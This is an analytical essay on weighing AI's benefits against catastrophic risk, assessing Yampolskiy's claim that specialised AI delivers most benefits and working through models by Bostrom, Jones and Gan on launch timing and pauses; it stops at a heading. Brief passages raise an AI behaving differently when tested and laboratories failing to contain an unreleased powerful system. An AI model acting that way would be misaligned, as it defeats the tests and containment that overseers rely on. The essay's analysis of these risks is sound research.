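# Weighing the risks and benefits of AI research, and whether specialised AI can deliver most of the benefits without general intelligence

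## The question, the claim and the terms

Research on artificial intelligence (AI) yields medicines, translation, weather forecasts and software. It also carries risks, which some researchers think include human extinction. How to weigh the two is one of the older questions in AI governance. One proposal is that laboratories keep building specialised systems, which do particular jobs such as predicting the shapes of proteins, but hold back from building systems that can do almost any mental work a person can. The proposal is worthwhile only if specialised systems can deliver most of what people want from AI, and carrying it out requires a way to tell which systems are specialised.

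In 2013 Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who works on AI safety, claimed that one can get "most conceivable benefits from domain expert AI" without artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine with a person's range of abilities). He was answering a user of the online forum LessWrong who had asked how to balance the risks and benefits of AI research. The user had been reading Yampolskiy's *Artificial intelligence safety engineering*, which calls for intelligent systems that can prove they are safe and suggests that expert boards vet AI research proposals. The user also wondered whether such boards were premature, since AGI was hard to imagine within five years, and what would happen if some country ignored the rules. Yampolskiy gave no figure or argument to support his claim.

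Another participant asked where the line ran between AGI and domain experts, and what the most AGI-like system was that would still count as a domain expert and therefore be "putatively safe to develop". The participant wrote that people use these terms loosely for broad clusters of ideas, which does no harm until someone proposes policy based on them.

Yampolskiy replied that a system is domain-specific if nobody can switch it to a different domain without redesigning it. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, cannot learn to sort mail from any number of demonstrations. Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, cannot drive a car. An average person can work as a cook, a driver or a babysitter, perhaps after some teaching, but without being redesigned. Yampolskiy said he had no example of AGI.

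The other participant accepted this, though the reply contained only easy cases and the question was about a hard one. Yampolskiy's own examples are also less firm than they look. In a blog post from the same year, *The Exponentially Accelerating Progress in Artificial Intelligence Raises Safety Questions* (2013), Yampolskiy called Watson "capable of mastering any domain of knowledge". This is an odd description of a domain-specific system, unless domains of knowledge differ from domains of work, a distinction he does not draw. He later argued in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* that humans are not general intelligences, which removes the test's only example of generality. Foundation models, which take on a new task when a user types an instruction, make the test even harder to apply.

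The forum user had noticed another tension. In an interview with MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, Yampolskiy had said that fully autonomous machines can never be safe and that nobody should construct them. Asked whether the world could conceivably carry out a policy of never building them, he answered "Conceivable yes, desirable NO". On the forum he said nearly the reverse, that giving up or delaying AGI was desirable but that he did not think anyone could implement it. The answers are consistent if in the interview he was rejecting restrictions on technology as heavy as those of the Amish or North Korea, and on the forum he was talking only about AGI. On that reading, the claim about domain experts matters a great deal, because it implies that the world would lose little by giving up AGI.

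He repeated the claim almost word for word in his 2015 book, *Artificial Superintelligence: A Futuristic Approach*, along with the examples of Deep Blue, the mail and the babysitter.

### What the terms mean

A specialised system is an AI system built for one domain. Yampolskiy called this domain-expert AI, and many others call it narrow AI. One example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. A system with a narrow range can still be very capable within it. *AI as IA* (2025) takes up Nick Bostrom's idea of "domain-specific" superintelligence, meaning a system that vastly outperforms people in one area and has no use outside it. Its examples are Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, and AlphaZero, the Google program that plays Go, chess and shogi at superhuman level. It adds that Deep Blue is the narrower of the two,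 so narrowness comes in degrees.

Narrow AI also has no clear lower boundary. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, remark that on the most extreme interpretation any program with an "if statement" counts as narrow AI. Anyone who accepts that interpretation can credit specialised systems with the benefits of nearly all software, which makes the claim that they deliver most of the benefits much easier to defend but much less interesting.

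A general system can do tasks in many domains without a redesign. ChatGPT and Claude, for example, can each debug a program, translate a letter and explain a tax form.

AGI is a stronger notion, a general system that at least matches people across most cognitive tasks. There is no agreed example, partly because there is no agreed definition. The computer scientists Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder, Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv make this complaint in an abstract reprinted in the blog post *The intelligent AI-based instruments of the future* (2026). They note that a common definition requires an AI that can do everything a human can do, and they doubt that humans are truly general. Some executives say that the industry has already reached AGI. Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god*, an opinion piece, calls those claims contentious because today's models still fall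 short in long-term planning and in reliability outside their training data. Yampolskiy's 2013 test counts a system as general if it can switch domains, and sets no standard for how well it must perform in each. When he writes "AGI" in that exchange, he describes something closer to a general system than to a machine that equals people at most things.

The usual definition of superintelligence is Bostrom's, an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This definition doesn't specify how such an intellect would work or whether it would be conscious. No current system is an accepted example, and Deep Blue and AlphaZero outperform humans only at the games they play.

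*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* criticises the idea that these terms form a single scale, with narrow AI at the bottom, humans and AGI in the middle and superintelligence at the top. On that scale, a system that succeeds only in a small range of tasks counts as subhuman even when it excels at them. AlphaFold has no sensible place on the scale, because it does something no person can do and is useless for everything else.

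An agent is a system that pursues a goal by taking actions over many steps, whereas a plain chatbot only answers. *Generative to Agentic AI* (2025), a survey, describes how agents act through tools, for instance by using a web browser to do someone's online shopping. Coding agents such as Claude Code read a program's files, edit them, run the tests and try again.

Agency and generality are separate properties, though people often confuse them. A driverless car is a specialised system that is also an agent, while a chatbot with no tools is a general system but hardly an agent. A rule against agents would therefore stop different research from a rule against general systems. Yampolskiy worries about both properties, sometimes together. According to Viet Nam News' *AI tools can bring benefits, but superintelligence poses different risks* (2026), he told a conference in Seoul that the main problem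 begins when AI stops being a tool under a person's control and becomes an agent that acts by itself. He also said that a narrow system usually fails within its limited task, while a general agent can fail in many more ways.

A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data that its developers or their customers can adapt or prompt for many tasks. The GPT models behind ChatGPT are a familiar example. A company can also sell a foundation model as a specialised product, such as a tool for summarising contracts, even though the model inside it remains general. It is not obvious whether regulators should treat such a product according to its specialised use or its general model.

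### Which benefits count against the risk

If a specialised system would help to cure a certain cancer just as soon as a general one, the cure is no reason to run the risks of the general system. The only benefits that count are those general systems would add to what specialised systems can deliver anyway. Arguments about AGI often leave this out. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety plans, rests on the belief that the benefits of AGI outweigh the risks if developers take proper precautions. It lists higher living standards, deeper knowledge and lower barriers to innovation as benefits, and says that never building AGI would prevent the harms but would mean giving up massive benefits. This compares having AGI with not having it, but does not address how much of the improvement in living standards would come from better specialised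 systems without AGI.

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) does ask the question, on a much smaller scale and with lessons drawn from policing. It recommends that a public agency check for a workable narrow tool before adopting a general-purpose one, and prefer the narrow tool where one exists, because bounded tasks and measurable outputs make safety easier to establish. But it concedes that in many cases the agency will not find one, since the data may not exist, the task may be too new or a bespoke tool may be too expensive. This concession, from a paper that favours narrow tools, is a reason not to assume that the extra benefit of general systems is small.

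A short sum shows how much depends on its size. The sum is an illustration made up for this purpose, it is nobody's published model, and its numbers are not estimates of anything. Let L be the value of what exists now and would be lost in a catastrophe. Let B be the total possible benefit of AI, and let s be the benefit share, the fraction of B that specialised systems could deliver alone. Let p be the probability of catastrophe that general systems add. A world that stays with specialised systems is worth L + sB. A world that builds general systems is worth L + B if it survives and nothing if it does not, which averages out at (1 − p)(L + B). So general systems are worth building only if

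(1 − p)(L + B) > L + sB.

Multiply out the left side, cancel the L that appears on both sides, and what remains is (1 − s)B > p(L + B). The break-even risk, the value of p at which the two worlds are worth the same, is therefore

(1 − s)B / (L + B).

The top of the fraction is the extra benefit. The bottom is everything that the gamble puts at stake.

If L = 400 and B = 100, AI at its best would add a quarter to the value of the world. The break-even risk is then 100/500, or 20%, if specialised systems could deliver none of the benefit (s = 0), 10% if they could deliver half (s = 0.5), and 2% if they could deliver nine tenths (s = 0.9). If the true risk is 5%, the world with general systems is worth 475. General systems are then the better choice at s = 0.5, where the specialised world is worth 450, but the worse choice at s = 0.9, where it is worth 490.

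For a fixed s, a larger B raises the break-even risk, but never beyond 1 − s. Someone who is sure that s is 0.9 should refuse any risk above 10%, however large the promised benefits. But s may change with B. If specialised systems can deliver 90 units of benefit out of a total of 100, s is 0.9 and the break-even risk is 2%. If general systems could raise the total to 1,000, the same 90 units make s only 0.09, and the break-even risk rises to 65%. Yampolskiy's phrase was "most *conceivable* benefits", and people who conceive of very different futures with AGI will disagree about s even when they agree on everything that specialised systems can do.

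His own wording has also varied. In 2013 he said "most", which means s above 0.5. In the example with L = 400 and B = 100, that allows any break-even risk from just under 10% down to zero. In an April 2026 interview (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2026), he said that you can get "all those awesome benefits from narrow systems", citing protein folding and expecting cures for cancer to follow, one disease at a time. Taken literally, that means s = 1, and no added risk is acceptable. Viet Nam News reports that in Seoul the same year he claimed only that narrow tools could bring much of the financial and knowledge benefits. Another of his remarks in the April interview weakens his case. When the hosts asked why companies build general systems if narrow ones would do, he said he suspected the reasons were money and power, and valued free mental and physical labour at something like $10 trillion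 a year. Not all of that would benefit humanity, since much of it would be wages that workers lose, but it is still a large sum to exclude from what narrow tools can offer.

The sum also makes the strong assumption that specialised systems add no risk of catastrophe. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker rate the failures of narrow AI as moderate, comparable to cybersecurity failures, but their list of such failures includes a nuclear early-warning system that falsely reported an attack in 1983. If specialised systems have dangers of this size, only the difference between their risk and that of general systems counts against general systems.

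It also assumes that a limit on general systems would hold. If one country refrains from building them and another goes ahead, the first gives up the benefits and still faces much of the risk. Yampolskiy was never hopeful about this. He told MIRI that he would not be surprised if the first AI came out of somebody's garage, and that nobody could do much to prevent it.

The sum leaves out timing. It counts neither the deaths that occur while a cure is delayed, which are a reason to move faster, nor the safety research that a delay would give time for, which is a reason to wait.

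Finally, the sum measures everything, including money, lives and knowledge, on one scale, and treats a gamble as worth its average outcome. The size of L depends heavily on what it includes, above all on whether it counts the lives of people not yet born. Some objections to AGI cannot be measured on that scale. In another blog post from 2013, Yampolskiy argued that a true AGI might be conscious and able to suffer, and that experiments on it would therefore be unethical, as some experiments on people and great apes are.

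## Formal models of how much risk is worth taking

The break-even formula represents the choice as a single gamble taken at one moment. Philosophers and economists have built fuller models, in which safety research lowers the risk over time, people die while they wait, and extra wealth matters less to someone who is already rich. Depending on their assumptions, these models imply that nearly any risk is worth accepting, or almost none. Most of this variation comes from assumptions about what people value, with little due to disagreement about AI.

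### Surgery instead of Russian roulette

Yampolskiy and others have compared building superintelligence to a game of Russian roulette. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) argues that the comparison is wrong, because a player who puts down the gun is safe, whereas people will keep dying if superintelligence is not built. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades. He instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease considering a bypass operation. The patient may die during surgery, but without it the small daily risk of death accumulates, and the patient can expect to live only several more months. Whether to operate, and when, depends on the danger of the surgery, the chance that a more skilful surgeon becomes available, and how good life would be afterwards.

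He takes the person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now. He leaves for future work the impersonal view, which also counts people who may exist later. He does not define AGI or superintelligence precisely. His argument assumes only an AI that could halt ageing if things went well and kill everyone if they went badly.

His first model offers two options, to launch superintelligence immediately or never. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, which is global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30), rounded. With it, medicine holds everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. Someone who faces that rate for ever can expect to live about 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy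 when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%.

The general version uses hazards. A hazard is the chance of dying in a given year for someone who has survived until then, and a constant hazard of m gives an expected 1/m years of life. Let m₀ be the hazard before the launch (1/40) and m₁ the hazard after a successful one (1/1,400). Let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching then raises quality-adjusted life expectancy when

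x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀).

If life after the launch is twice as good, the cut-off rises only from 97% to almost 99%, because a life expectancy of 1,400 years already puts it close to 100%. Quality matters more if superintelligence adds only 20 years, so that people can expect 60 instead of 40. The cut-off is then 33% if life is no better than before and 67% if it is twice as good. The 97% figure therefore depends mainly on the assumption that superintelligence would stop people from ageing. Bostrom calls 1,400 years conservative because the estimate excludes gains from accidents that a superintelligence might prevent and from more exotic possibilities such as copying minds into computers, but it will not seem conservative to a reader who doubts that anything will stop ageing soon.

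### If medicine improves without superintelligence

The 97% comes from the earlier break-even formula, with L = 40 (the years people would lose), B = 1,360 (the years superintelligence would add) and a benefit share of zero, which gives 1,360/1,400. A benefit share of zero means that a world without superintelligence gets none of the extra years, whereas Yampolskiy claims that specialised systems would deliver most of them.

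The figures below illustrate how Bostrom's model behaves under a different assumption and are not his own results. If specialised medicine raises life expectancy without superintelligence from 40 years to M, the cut-off becomes 1 − M/1,400. The last column discounts future years of life by 3% a year, the middle of the three rates he uses elsewhere in the paper. Discounting adds 0.03 to both hazards.

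| Years of life expected without superintelligence | Cut-off, no discounting | Cut-off, 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 97% | 44% |
| 60 | 96% | 34% |
| 100 | 93% | 23% |
| 700 | 50% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 29% | 1% |

Without discounting, specialised medicine must deliver very large gains to change the cut-off much. Twenty extra years of life for everyone would be a historic medical achievement, but it would lower the cut-off by only about one percentage point. To lower the cut-off to 10%, specialised systems would have to deliver 1,260 years of life, or 90% of the total gain. With discounting, the cut-off starts much lower and falls much faster, because the distant centuries that only superintelligence could provide have little value. Somebody who discounts the future at this rate therefore has a far stronger reason to ask what specialised systems can do first.

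The table covers only the length of life. If people could expect 700 years anyway but superintelligence would make each year twice as good, the discounted cut-off would be 51% instead of 2%. That may be a good argument for superintelligence, but the comparison with surgery no longer applies, because the patient isn't dying.

Bostrom thinks improvements in medicine before superintelligence are unlikely to bring a large, quick fall in death rates, because new treatments must pass long clinical trials and then take time to reach most of the world. He also notes that specialised systems could raise death rates, for instance by helping people make new bioweapons or by running swarms of armed drones. On balance, he expects that any sudden change in mortality around the arrival of AGI would be an increase.

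But he grants that an effective treatment for ageing, from AI short of AGI or from ordinary research, could make the best launch date considerably later. Even before such a treatment existed, if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, since most of them would still be alive. About as many people would die during those 50 years of safety research as would die during a wait of less than ten years today.

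A fall in mortality has a smaller effect in his model, though, than this example suggests. If the death rate drops to 1/1,400 when AGI becomes possible, and the discount rate is 3%, the best pause gets longer, but not dramatically. One reason is that he assumes safety research makes its largest gains early in a pause. The other is that the discount rate now outweighs the death rate, so the main reason to hurry is impatience for a better life rather than fear of death. At a 1.5% discount rate the best pauses are longer, especially where the initial risk is very high.

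He carefully varies the speed of safety research, the discount rate and the degree of risk aversion, but never estimates how likely such a medical breakthrough is. That probability bears more directly than the other three factors on whether specialised systems are enough.

### Choosing a launch date

In the second group of models the launch can happen at any time, and safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year. Waiting makes the launch safer, but people die in the meantime. If p₀ is the risk today and r the continuous rate at which it shrinks, the risk at time t is p₀e^(−rt), and remaining life expectancy is

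(1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁.

The first term is the number of years people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see the launch, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow.

The best date balances the gains and losses from a short further wait. A fraction m₀ of people die each year, and each of them loses a chance of 1 − p at the long life, where p is the current risk. Those who survive gain a reduction in risk of p × r. They also gain a year of ordinary life, which is worth m₁ of a 1,400-year life. Setting the loss equal to the gains, m₀(1 − p) = pr + m₁, gives the risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile:

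p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

The table shows what this rule recommends for several starting points, worked out from the formula.

| Yearly fall in risk | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% | Risk at which waiting stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | 14 years | 69% |
| 5% | none | 9 years | 18 years | 32% |
| 10% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 19% |
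| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1% |

The stopping rule does not depend on the starting risk. If safety research removes a tenth of the risk each year, a world that starts at 80% and a world that starts at 50% both launch at 19%, though the first waits longer. Waits are longest when research progresses at a middling rate, because fast research soon makes the risk low enough to launch, and very slow research reduces it too little to justify many deaths during the wait. The rule also permits launches that most people would find appalling. If safety research removes 1% of the risk each year, an immediate launch is optimal under the rule even with a 50% chance of killing everyone.

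Discounting on its own lengthens the best wait before launch, because it reduces the value of later centuries but barely affects the risk of dying soon. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, a 3% discount rate raises the best wait from about 9 years to 11. If life after the launch is twice as good as life before, the wait drops to 7 years. Even an infinitely good life would not bring it below about three and a half years, because once the prize is large enough, only the chance of reaching it matters. If the difference in quality is large enough, a higher discount rate shortens the wait, because an impatient person is less willing to spend years in the worse world.

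Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining life or ends it. Bostrom also accounts for this reluctance, using a utility function in which the value of x years of life is proportional to x^0.74, an exponent taken from research on how patients value time. Value then grows more slowly than the number of years, so a person would refuse the coin flip. But it never levels off, and the main result changes little. For 40 years against 1,400, the cut-off falls from 97% to about 93%.

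The most elaborate models split the wait into two phases. In the first, AGI does not exist yet and researchers can study only weaker systems. In the second, a system is ready but nobody has deployed it widely. Bostrom assumes that safety progress is very rapid for the first weeks or months of the second phase, because researchers can examine the real system and use it to help them, and then slows down in stages. Under these assumptions, the best plan in many scenarios is to hurry through the first phase and pause in the second for some months or a few years, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

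This advice depends on the assumption about where safety research is productive. It also counts against staying with specialised systems, because that would mean stopping in the first phase, where he assumes safety research is less productive. He does not offer the advice as firm policy, and he lists more than a dozen ways a pause could go wrong, including secret projects, a shift of the work to armed forces, and a temporary halt that becomes a permanent ban.

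### Consent, distribution and future people

The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls the accelerationist position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He accepts that a successful superintelligence would probably extend lives enormously, but objects that the model assumes people want as much well-being for themselves as they can get, when most people also care about other things. He suspects that the average person, asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 a thousand-year life would justify, would find the question absurd rather than answer 95% or even 1%. He considers it paternalism to launch superintelligence on people's behalf if their stated wishes are so far from what the model assumes. He would want the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and notes that the paper he is criticising does not discuss consent.

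Bostrom thinks people's concern for one another roughly cancels out. An old woman may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they may want an earlier one for hers. As Haggstrom replies, this still covers only people alive today and leaves out concern for generations not yet born. He calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" that would let Bostrom disown reckless conclusions as mere results of an assumption. Bostrom has answered critics that he considers the person-affecting view only one element of a plausible mixed view, worth examining separately. He also says that governments behave more as if they cared about their current citizens than as if they weighed all possible future people equally.

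That is a fair defence of studying the assumption, but it does not make the results robust to small departures from it. Suppose each living person values the survival of humanity, apart from their own life, as much as F extra years of life for themselves. Extinction is then as bad for each of them as losing 40 + F years of life, and the cut-off becomes 1,360/(1,400 + F). It falls from 97% to 49% if F is 1,400, to 10% if F is 12,200, and to 1% if F is about 135,000. These are large numbers of years, but nobody has measured what the right number is, and some people would give their own lives to prevent human extinction.

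The old, the ill and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so in the model they should want an earlier launch than young people in comfortable circumstances. Bostrom therefore argues that a policy which gives extra weight to the worst off should move faster. He notes in a footnote that the probability of catastrophe can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. Under that reading, the simplest model allows killing 96% of people for certain so that the other 4% can live for 1,400 years. Almost anyone would call that monstrous. Yet for somebody who cares even slightly about the future, it is better than a 96% chance of killing everyone, because the survivors could have children.

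Bostrom replies that the simplest model is meant to show only when life expectancy rises, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He adds that selecting people to kill may differ morally from letting a technology go ahead, even if the numbers match, and that a lottery leaves very unequal outcomes. Both replies are reasonable, but they imply that the paper's most quotable number is little help in deciding how much risk to accept.

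The impersonal view shifts the balance towards delay. Bostrom argued for this in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which, according to his 2026 paper, showed that even very long delays in technology can be worthwhile if they lower the risk to humanity's existence. If civilisation could last a billion years, a ten-year delay would lose one part in a hundred million of its future, so cutting the risk of extinction by more than that would outweigh the delay. A cut of one percentage point would make up for a delay of ten million years. Haggstrom recalls a stronger claim from a 2013 paper by Bostrom, that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives.

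Delay is also risky, because something else may destroy civilisation in the meantime. Damon Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), as summarised by Bostrom, finds that the best time to deploy AGI is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the level of the background risk. If other dangers carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, waiting is best until another year of safety research would improve the odds by no more than 0.1%.

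The impersonal view supports using specialised systems, possibly for a very long time, while the risk of general ones comes down. None of this supports giving up general systems for ever. A civilisation that permanently settles for the specialised share of the benefits forgoes an enormous amount over a billion years, which raises the break-even risk again. The case for a permanent restriction therefore depends much more on Yampolskiy's claim about "most conceivable benefits" than the case for a temporary one does.

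### Wealth against extinction

The economist Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) asks how much risk faster economic growth is worth. Bostrom describes its central model as a planner who decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. Running it longer makes people richer if they survive, but raises the total risk of extinction. How long the planner should run it is highly sensitive to curvature, meaning how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

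A one-off gamble, with illustrative numbers that are not Jones's, shows why. Suppose a year of life today is worth five times what a person consumes in it, and an AI will either multiply everyone's consumption by ten or a hundred, or kill everyone. Economists usually describe the curvature of utility with a parameter γ. At γ = 0, an extra dollar is worth as much to a rich person as to a poor one. At γ = 1, which is logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of value. At γ = 2, someone ten times richer gets a hundredth as much value from an extra dollar. If the new wealth adds value G to the year's original 5, the break-even risk of extinction is G/(5 + G).

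| Curvature | Consumption × 10 | Consumption × 100 | Unlimited consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 | 64% | 95% | 100% |
| γ = 1 | 32% | 48% | 100% |
| γ = 2 | 15% | 17% | 17% |
| γ = 3 | 9% | 9% | 9% |

When γ is above 1, wealth can add only a limited amount to the value of a life. At γ = 2, no amount of money can add more than 1 to the original 5, while extinction takes away all 5. A planner with that utility function will refuse a 20% risk of extinction however much growth AI would bring. Logarithmic utility has no such limit, so enough growth can justify any risk below 100%.

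Longer life avoids the ceiling because it adds years of life, which are what extinction destroys. If AI makes people ten times richer, doubling their remaining years as well raises the break-even risk at γ = 2 from 15% to 58%. This fits Bostrom's account of Jones's result, that letting AI reduce mortality greatly increases the total risk worth tolerating. It also explains why Bostrom's adjustment for risk aversion had so little effect. He applies a mild curvature of 0.26 to years of life, while economists apply a much stronger one to money.

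Curvature also changes the share of the benefits that specialised systems deliver. Suppose specialised systems alone could make everyone three times richer and general systems ten times richer. Specialised systems would then deliver 22% of the gain measured in money, but 48% of the gain measured in value at γ = 1 and 74% at γ = 2. The break-even risk for going on to general systems falls from 50% at γ = 0 to 16% at γ = 1 and 4% at γ = 2. Two people who agree on every economic forecast can therefore disagree about whether specialised systems deliver most of the benefits, because one of them thinks the first tripling of income matters more than the gains after it.

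Jones's later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), considers paying to reduce the risk. Suppose, with the same made-up numbers, that a person has 40 years left, each worth five years' consumption. Removing a 1% risk of death is then worth 1% of 200 years' consumption, or two years' consumption. How much society should spend also depends on how much risk the money removes, which is much harder to know.

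### Waiting in order to learn

In the models discussed so far, waiting helps because safety research lowers the risk at a known rate. Waiting can also help by revealing how large the risk is. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites economic models of how fast to adopt a technology while society learns about its harms, including Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024).

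A made-up example shows how learning can justify slow adoption. A technology is worth 100 if it is harmless and does 300 of damage if it is harmful, and there is a 20% chance that it is harmful. Adopting it now is worth 80 − 60 = 20 on average. Suppose a few years of limited use would reveal whether it is harmful but lose a tenth of the benefit. Society could then adopt it only if it proves harmless, which is worth 0.8 × 90 = 72 on average. Waiting is much better, even for someone who is optimistic about the technology and neutral about risk. If society could undo the damage at a cost of 20, adopting now would be worth 76, slightly more than waiting. Slow adoption is therefore most valuable where mistakes are irreversible and limited use is informative.

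The second condition is a problem for a strategy that begins with specialised systems. People may learn little about how a general agent behaves from years of using a protein-folding program. If the dangers of general systems appear only in those systems, using specialised ones first provides time and benefits but little information about the dangers.

Bostrom also models how developers could learn about the risk through testing. When AGI first becomes possible, the risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Researchers run a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by a fifth, and a system with risk p fails the test with probability p. The average risk at the start is 50%. Leaving aside the safety work done in the meantime, a single pass lowers it to about 20% and a single failure raises it to about 80%. The best policy is to launch soon after a run of passes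 and hold back after failures, rather than to set a launch date in advance. Such tests can distinguish a terrible system from a tolerable one, but rarely a 10% risk from a 20% one. The model also assumes that the system behaves no differently when tested, and that whoever is in charge will act on a failure.

Whether slowing down helps depends on where the danger comes from. According to Gan, Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2026) separates risk that accrues with time from risk that accrues with progress. Gan draws a similar distinction using Bostrom's older terms, state hazard and step hazard. State hazard is the danger of having a system of a given capability in the world, and it grows with every month the system exists. Step hazard is the danger of moving to a stronger system whose properties nobody knows, and it depends on how far the frontier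 moves, not how fast. Slowing down leaves the total step hazard unchanged and adds months of state hazard. So if people learn nothing during a slowdown, it makes the world less safe, unless going fast is dangerous in itself. An earlier version of Aschenbrenner's model, which Bostrom cites, suggests that faster growth can improve long-run survival by shortening the period in which humanity can destroy itself but is not yet rich enough to spend heavily on safety.

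### A risk ceiling with a deadline

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, applies this accounting to current proposals for pacing AI laboratories. A regulator promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe under a ceiling and, so that a rival does not take the lead, to delay no milestone by more than a year. Nobody knows how much protection a month of safety research provides. If it provides little, staying under the ceiling can require years of delay, and the regulator must then break one of the promises.

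The model follows a laboratory from the Automated Coder, an AI that can do all of software engineering, to an AI that beats top experts at virtually every mental task. The laboratory divides its computing power among customers, research on capabilities and research on safety. With capability F and a stock of safety knowledge S, the hazard is

[h(F) + k(F) × speed of progress] × e^(−S).

Here h is the state hazard, k the step hazard for each unit of progress, and safety knowledge reduces both by the same proportion.

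At full speed, reaching the final system takes 18 months and ends in catastrophe with a probability of 75%. Without any safety knowledge, the final system would have a state hazard about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research must halve the hazard almost six times. If all computing power goes to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months and the total is about 17 months, well within the 30-month deadline. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no plan can meet both the deadline and the hazard ceiling.

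Gan then constructs a plan that keeps them if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed level. The laboratory does only safety research for the first year, then repeats the development it would have done at full speed, one year late. Because its computing power has quadrupled in the meantime, this development takes an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest goes to safety. At the 69% level, the plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, and all of it over the first two years, because they get nothing until month 30. At the assumed productivity, the remaining risk is 2%. Another plan at the assumed productivity leaves a risk of 8%, with a smaller loss to customers of 4.1% of the five-year value.

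The drop from 75% to 8% rests on judgements borrowed from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. These include the 18 months, the 75%, the year of lead over a rival, and a guess that strict safety rules would reduce the risk to about 40%. Gan treats those rules as a 12-month pause and calculates how productive safety research would have to be to produce that reduction. On this calculation, a month of ordinary safety work removes 8.3% of all later risk. The model's results depend mainly on this figure, which comes from a guess about the effect of a policy that nobody has tried. Gan says that the numbers are not estimates and notes that other forecasters put the risk of catastrophe far lower.

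The model's logic is more useful than its percentages. It shows, for example, that some popular rules can increase the risk. One proposal guarantees minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research, which slows development. If safety research achieves nothing, this proposal raises the risk by 5.4 percentage points. Requiring laboratories to do their research with older models raises it by 16.8 points. The good results also depend on the model's assumptions. If development would have taken 36 months anyway, the year-long plan reduces five-year services by 43%. If half of what researchers learn from early systems no longer applies to later ones, the plan needs safety research to be more productive than Gan assumes.

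Gan and Bostrom disagree about when to pause. In Gan's main scenario, a pause is most valuable at the beginning, and from about month 16 a pause with the ordinary level of safety research makes things worse. Bostrom recommends hurrying to AGI and pausing there. They differ partly over how quickly safety research improves as systems get stronger. If its yield triples along the way and half of the early knowledge is lost, Gan's best pause also moves later, to month 9. They also differ over what a finished but unreleased system does during the pause. In Bostrom's standard model it does nothing, and people die only of the usual causes. In Gan's, a powerful system is dangerous for as long as it exists. The case for Gan's early pause is therefore stronger if laboratories cannot reliably contain such a system.

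### The missing option

None of these three models lets the decision-maker choose specialised systems as a policy. Bostrom compares launching with a world where people die at today's rate, and includes better medicine only as a background change. In Jones's model, as Bostrom describes it, the planner decides how long to run one kind of AI. In Gan's model, the laboratory always reaches the final system, and the regulator controls only the route and the date.

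The closest option in Gan's model to stopping short of general intelligence is to halt permanently at the Automated Coder. Gan did not run this case, but his figures allow a rough estimate of the risk. The system starts with a state hazard of 0.235% a month. If the laboratory continues to devote the usual 5% of its computing power to safety, the hazard shrinks by 8.3% each month, and the total risk over all future time is about 2.7%. If safety research is half as productive, the total is about 5%. If it achieves nothing, the hazard stays at nearly 3% a year and catastrophe eventually becomes certain. An Automated Coder is also far more dangerous to keep than a program that folds proteins.

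On these numbers, a permanent halt is not obviously safer than the careful route to the final system, which carries a 2% risk at the same productivity. But Gan assumes in the main scenario that the danger ends once the final system exists, perhaps because a system still under control would help keep its successors safe. This assumption favours finishing the system. If the danger continues afterwards, the total risk is higher than 2%, and halting looks much better.

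## Arguments over whether specialised systems are enough

The formal models do not show how large a share of AI's benefits specialised systems could deliver. People who think the share is large mostly argue from cases and principles, and they use "specialised system" to mean different things. Some of their best arguments support a general system that is restricted in some other way.

### Goals that seem to need no general system

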